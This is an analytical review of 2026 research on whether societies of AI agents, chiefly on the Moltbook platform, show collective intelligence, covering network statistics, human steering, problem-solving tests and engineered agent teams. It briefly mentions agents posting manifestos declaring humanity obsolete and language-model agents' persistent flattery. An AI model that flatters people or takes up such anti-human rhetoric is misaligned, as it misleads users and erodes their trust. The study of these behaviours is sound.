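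### From the waking network to societies of agents

Vinge suggested in 1993 that a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, but he offered no detailed mechanism. In Turchin's terms, this would require a metasystem transition, in which a new level of control forms over parts that had acted separately, but he doesn't explain how this would happen in a computer network. Heylighen's account of a "global brain" is more specific. He compares people and computers to neurons, and the links between web pages to synapses. If links grew stronger whenever people followed them, the web could learn associations that nobody had deliberately put there.

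Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, bring the idea up to date. They call the picture of a single machine raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" and expect an explosion that is plural and social. They describe three mechanisms:

- Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 argue with themselves. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning comes to resemble a debate in which several voices question and check one another. Evans and his co-authors report that this debate is a cause of the models' accuracy on hard problems.
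- People and AI agents form "centaurs", mixed teams in which one person may direct many agents or one agent may serve many people.
- An agent facing a complex task copies itself, gives each copy a part of the task, and combines the results. The copies can do the same.

The evidence for the first mechanism is the strongest, but it does not easily apply to large groups of agents. Training adjusts every part of a reasoning model towards the same correct answer, and no comparable process adjusts thousands of agents with different owners.

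Evans and colleagues also argue from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe. This is a fair point about where intelligence can reside, but writing and bureaucracy took many centuries to develop, so they are poor precedents for a sudden change.

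In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. They count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms large human organisations as well as individuals. They also explain where the members of such a collective would come from. If better chips, more spending and better algorithms keep increasing effective computing power tenfold each year, then in a decade developers could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today. Those copies would still need a way to combine their work.

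### The excitement about Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are meant only to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Some debated whether they were conscious, some founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and some published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. Evans and his co-authors wrote more cautiously of "embryonic glimpses" of a future with billions of interacting minds.

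### A familiar shape

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) examined the platform's first three and a half days, in which 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The number of posts and comments per agent approximately followed a power law with an exponent of 1.70. This exponent is not the gamma of a scale-free network, which describes the number of links per agent. In the network of replies, more than 97 per cent of agents belonged to the largest connected cluster, and the average distance between two of them was 2.91 links, slightly less than on Facebook in the early 2010s.

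The agents connected with each other much more than they conversed, and only 6.5 per cent of comments received a reply. More than a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates accounted for 16 per cent of the total.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compared a snapshot of Moltbook from 2 February with published figures for human networks. Moltbook had about as many links as a human network of its size. But its agents seldom replied to agents that had commented on them, and groups of three connected agents were rarer than in randomly rewired networks where each agent kept the same number of links. Hou and Ji counted these groups in a random sample of 5,000 agents. They also report unusually high clustering, which means that two neighbours of an agent are often linked to each other. This is hard to reconcile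 with the shortage of connected groups of three.

Some of the early power laws did not last. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed Moltbook until October and collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. During the launch, the number of comments per post was consistent with a power law. Over the whole period, a log-normal distribution or a power law with a cut-off fitted better. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than a factor of ten, a decline that does not fit the early stage of an explosion.

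The same data can be used to test whether discussions behave like avalanches in a critical state. In that state, each event triggers one more on average, and a tree of events 100 times as large should be ten times as deep. On Moltbook, De Marzo and colleagues found that a thread with 100 times as many comments was only about 1.6 times as deep. Popular posts attracted more direct replies, but the exchanges beneath them were hardly longer.

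De Marzo and his co-authors warn that misinformation has no epidemic threshold on Moltbook because engagement there is scale-free. Their measurements do not support this, because the theorem about thresholds concerns links per node and they measured comments per post. A log-normal also fits the tail of their data better than a pure power law does.

### Hubs made of spam

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, tested how much the network depends on its hubs. They linked 39,924 accounts by who commented on whom, then removed accounts in three ways. The table gives the giant component's size as a share of its original size.

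| Accounts removed | Chosen at random | Those that the most others had commented on | Those that had commented on the most others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

After 20 per cent of accounts were removed at random, the component could be at most 80 per cent of its original size, so almost all the remaining accounts were still connected. Removing the busiest commenters broke the network apart, as the theory of attacks on hubs predicts. This prediction does not depend on a pure power law, and Sodano and colleagues say the network is not strictly scale-free.

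Much of the activity that connected the network may have been spam, however, and the busiest commenters were probably not leaders of a society. In this data set the median account wrote a single comment, while one account wrote about 121,000, nearly 8 per cent of the total. In Ning Li's data, four accounts posting within fractions of a second of one another produced 32 per cent of all comments.

It is also unclear whether the hubs grew by preferential attachment. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that early accounts collected far more upvotes over the first twelve days, which fits a "rich get richer" process, but the comparison does not correct for the extra time those accounts had to collect them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that no hubs of influence lasted, whereas in the Barabási–Albert model the oldest hubs usually remain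 the most connected.

Even a perfect power law would not be evidence of collective intelligence. If someone replaced every agent on Moltbook with a short program that posted a fixed message at the same times and in the same places, the degrees, path lengths and giant component would stay the same, although nothing in the network could think. The nodes of the Barabási–Albert model cannot think either, and they produce a cleaner power law than Moltbook did. Holtz makes the related point that such large-scale patterns arise in many networks that are not social.

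### Who was steering the agents

Moltbook had two possible sources of order besides self-organisation, the people who owned the agents and the instructions that the site gave them.

The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that anyone could post under any agent's name. Ning Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents check the site on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li's measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but give 1.4.

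Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li classes 15.3 per cent as autonomous (scores below 0.5), 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1) and the rest as ambiguous. Li also traced six viral episodes, including the religion and the claims of consciousness. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions built into the site, and one was mixed.

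One piece of evidence supports the method. After a security breach, the site closed for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But irregular timing can have other causes. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found it in 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents. These typically acted again within four minutes, and often within one, which suggests scripts working in bursts. The site also changed how often agents checked it during Li's two weeks, from every few hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours followed by fifty of half an hour, would score 1.2 and count as human-influenced even if no person had intervened. The 54.8 per cent figure may therefore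 be too high. The viral episodes are still poor evidence of machines organising themselves, because nobody can rule out that people started them.

Zerhoudi and her or his co-authors traced much of the remaining order to three text files.

The site publishes these files, and every agent fetches one of them on each check and works through it like a checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the files. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. When a redesigned checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by almost half. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

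The files also help explain patterns that look social. Some 63 per cent of posts went to one community, "general", which was used in every code example in the files. In 91.4 per cent of threads the original author never commented again, and for most of the period the checklist did not include looking for replies. These are before-and-after comparisons on a fast-changing site, and some changes coincided, so the exact effects are uncertain. Other habits, such as flattery and a uniform vocabulary, persisted through all six changes and probably come from the language models. Hou and Ji likewise conclude that Moltbook is a hybrid of people and AI rather than a fully self-organising society.

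### Testing whether the group beats its best member

Better evidence would be a group that solves problems its members cannot solve alone. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) define collective intelligence as a group achieving a better result than its best member working alone. They tested Moltbook by posting three kinds of task from accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents.

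| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Results where agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 threads reached the right answer |
| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments were right |
| Counting on from the last number in the thread | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments were right |

Moltbook's threads scored 0.14 per cent across all the exam questions, while the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, scored 15.7 per cent. The gap is mostly due to Moltbook's agents ignoring questions, which they were free to do, while the model had to answer every one.

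The 35 threads with comments allow a fairer comparison, but the sample is small. The threads got three questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. Chance matters a lot at this size. GPT-5.2 got five of the same questions right in one run and three in another. Threads as a whole did no better than their best single comments in any subject. Li and colleagues also gave nine models the discussions, without any explicit answers, as a hint. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

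In the arithmetic task, which is the most informative, 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were right, so the agents could combine facts from several sources when they tried. The test shows that Moltbook had little or no collective intelligence in early 2026, but not that such agents are incapable of it. They might do better on a site that gave them a reason to answer.

### Could a society of agents tip suddenly?

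In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that hubs in Moltbook's network turn group discussions into broadcasts, which keeps the site below a threshold for abrupt collective change.

They demonstrated such a threshold in simulations of 100 simple agents that could adopt a norm. The agents met in random groups of three, and an agent adopted the norm only if both of the others already had. When 5 per cent of agents started with the norm, its share fell to 1.6 per cent. When 15 per cent did, it rose to 96.6 per cent. At 10 per cent, some runs ended near zero and others near 96 per cent, with none in between. The cause resembles that of the collapse in interdependent networks. The chance that two random agents have both adopted the norm is the square of the share of adopters, so it is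 1 in 400 at 5 per cent and 1 in 44 at 15 per cent.

This is a real discontinuity in the final state, and it supports the idea that a population of agents could change its conventions abruptly. Its connection to Moltbook is weaker, because the simulations varied group size and did not include hubs. When agents met in pairs and one adopter was enough to persuade another agent, starting with 5 per cent adopters led to 91 per cent adoption, so groups made the change more abrupt but harder to start.

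Lu and colleagues placed Moltbook below the threshold using a formula that combines four measures of network structure. The formula gave 0.65 for Moltbook and 1.25 for people at a conference. Across 500 combinations of the model's uncertain settings, the conference always scored well above Moltbook, but the model allowed abrupt change at the conference and not on Moltbook in only 31 per cent of them. Adoption also depended greatly on the choice of language model, ranging from almost none to almost all in trials of 22 language models under identical conditions.

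They acknowledge that adopting a norm is not the same as intelligence, though they consider it a prerequisite. A group of agents may also suddenly agree on something that is wrong.

### Engineered teams

Large groups of agents have solved difficult problems when people gave them a goal. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents' combined running time was about 100 years.

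That total does not measure how much the agents helped one another. Suppose each of 10,000 agents works alone and has a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 96 per cent. By Li and colleagues' definition this would not be collective intelligence, because the team does far better than a typical member but only as well as its best one. There would also be no threshold, since the chance of success rises smoothly with team size, from 28 per cent for 1,000 agents to 63 per cent for 3,000.

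If one agent's partial result became the starting point for another's, the group did more than its members could do separately, but people might have planned the exchange. Two comparisons would be needed before anyone could credit the proof to self-organisation. The first would give the same computing time to agents that cannot communicate, to measure what communication adds. The second would compare agents that divide the work among themselves with agents that follow a fixed plan, to measure what self-organisation adds.

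The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Unlike Moltbook's agents, OpenAI's had the advantage of a shared goal and a reliable way to check whether they had reached it. Most of the teams that Li and colleagues review also depend on people to assign roles, set the speaking order and split up the task. These teams usually have fewer than twenty agents.

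A designed system can still organise itself. Evans and his co-authors give the example of a swarm of about a thousand small robots that assembles itself by following local rules. No controller steers the robots, but engineers chose rules that would produce the result. Evans and his co-authors want something similar for AI, with institutions like courts and markets whose roles any suitable agent can fill. Their social explosion would therefore depend on deliberate construction at least as much as on spontaneous order.

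Engineered teams can grow much faster than human organisations, because a company with enough computing power can start thousands of trained agents at once. Cost will limit how widely people use them at first. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. They think AI may bring a series of transformations, with breakthroughs in one field after another, rather than a single leap.
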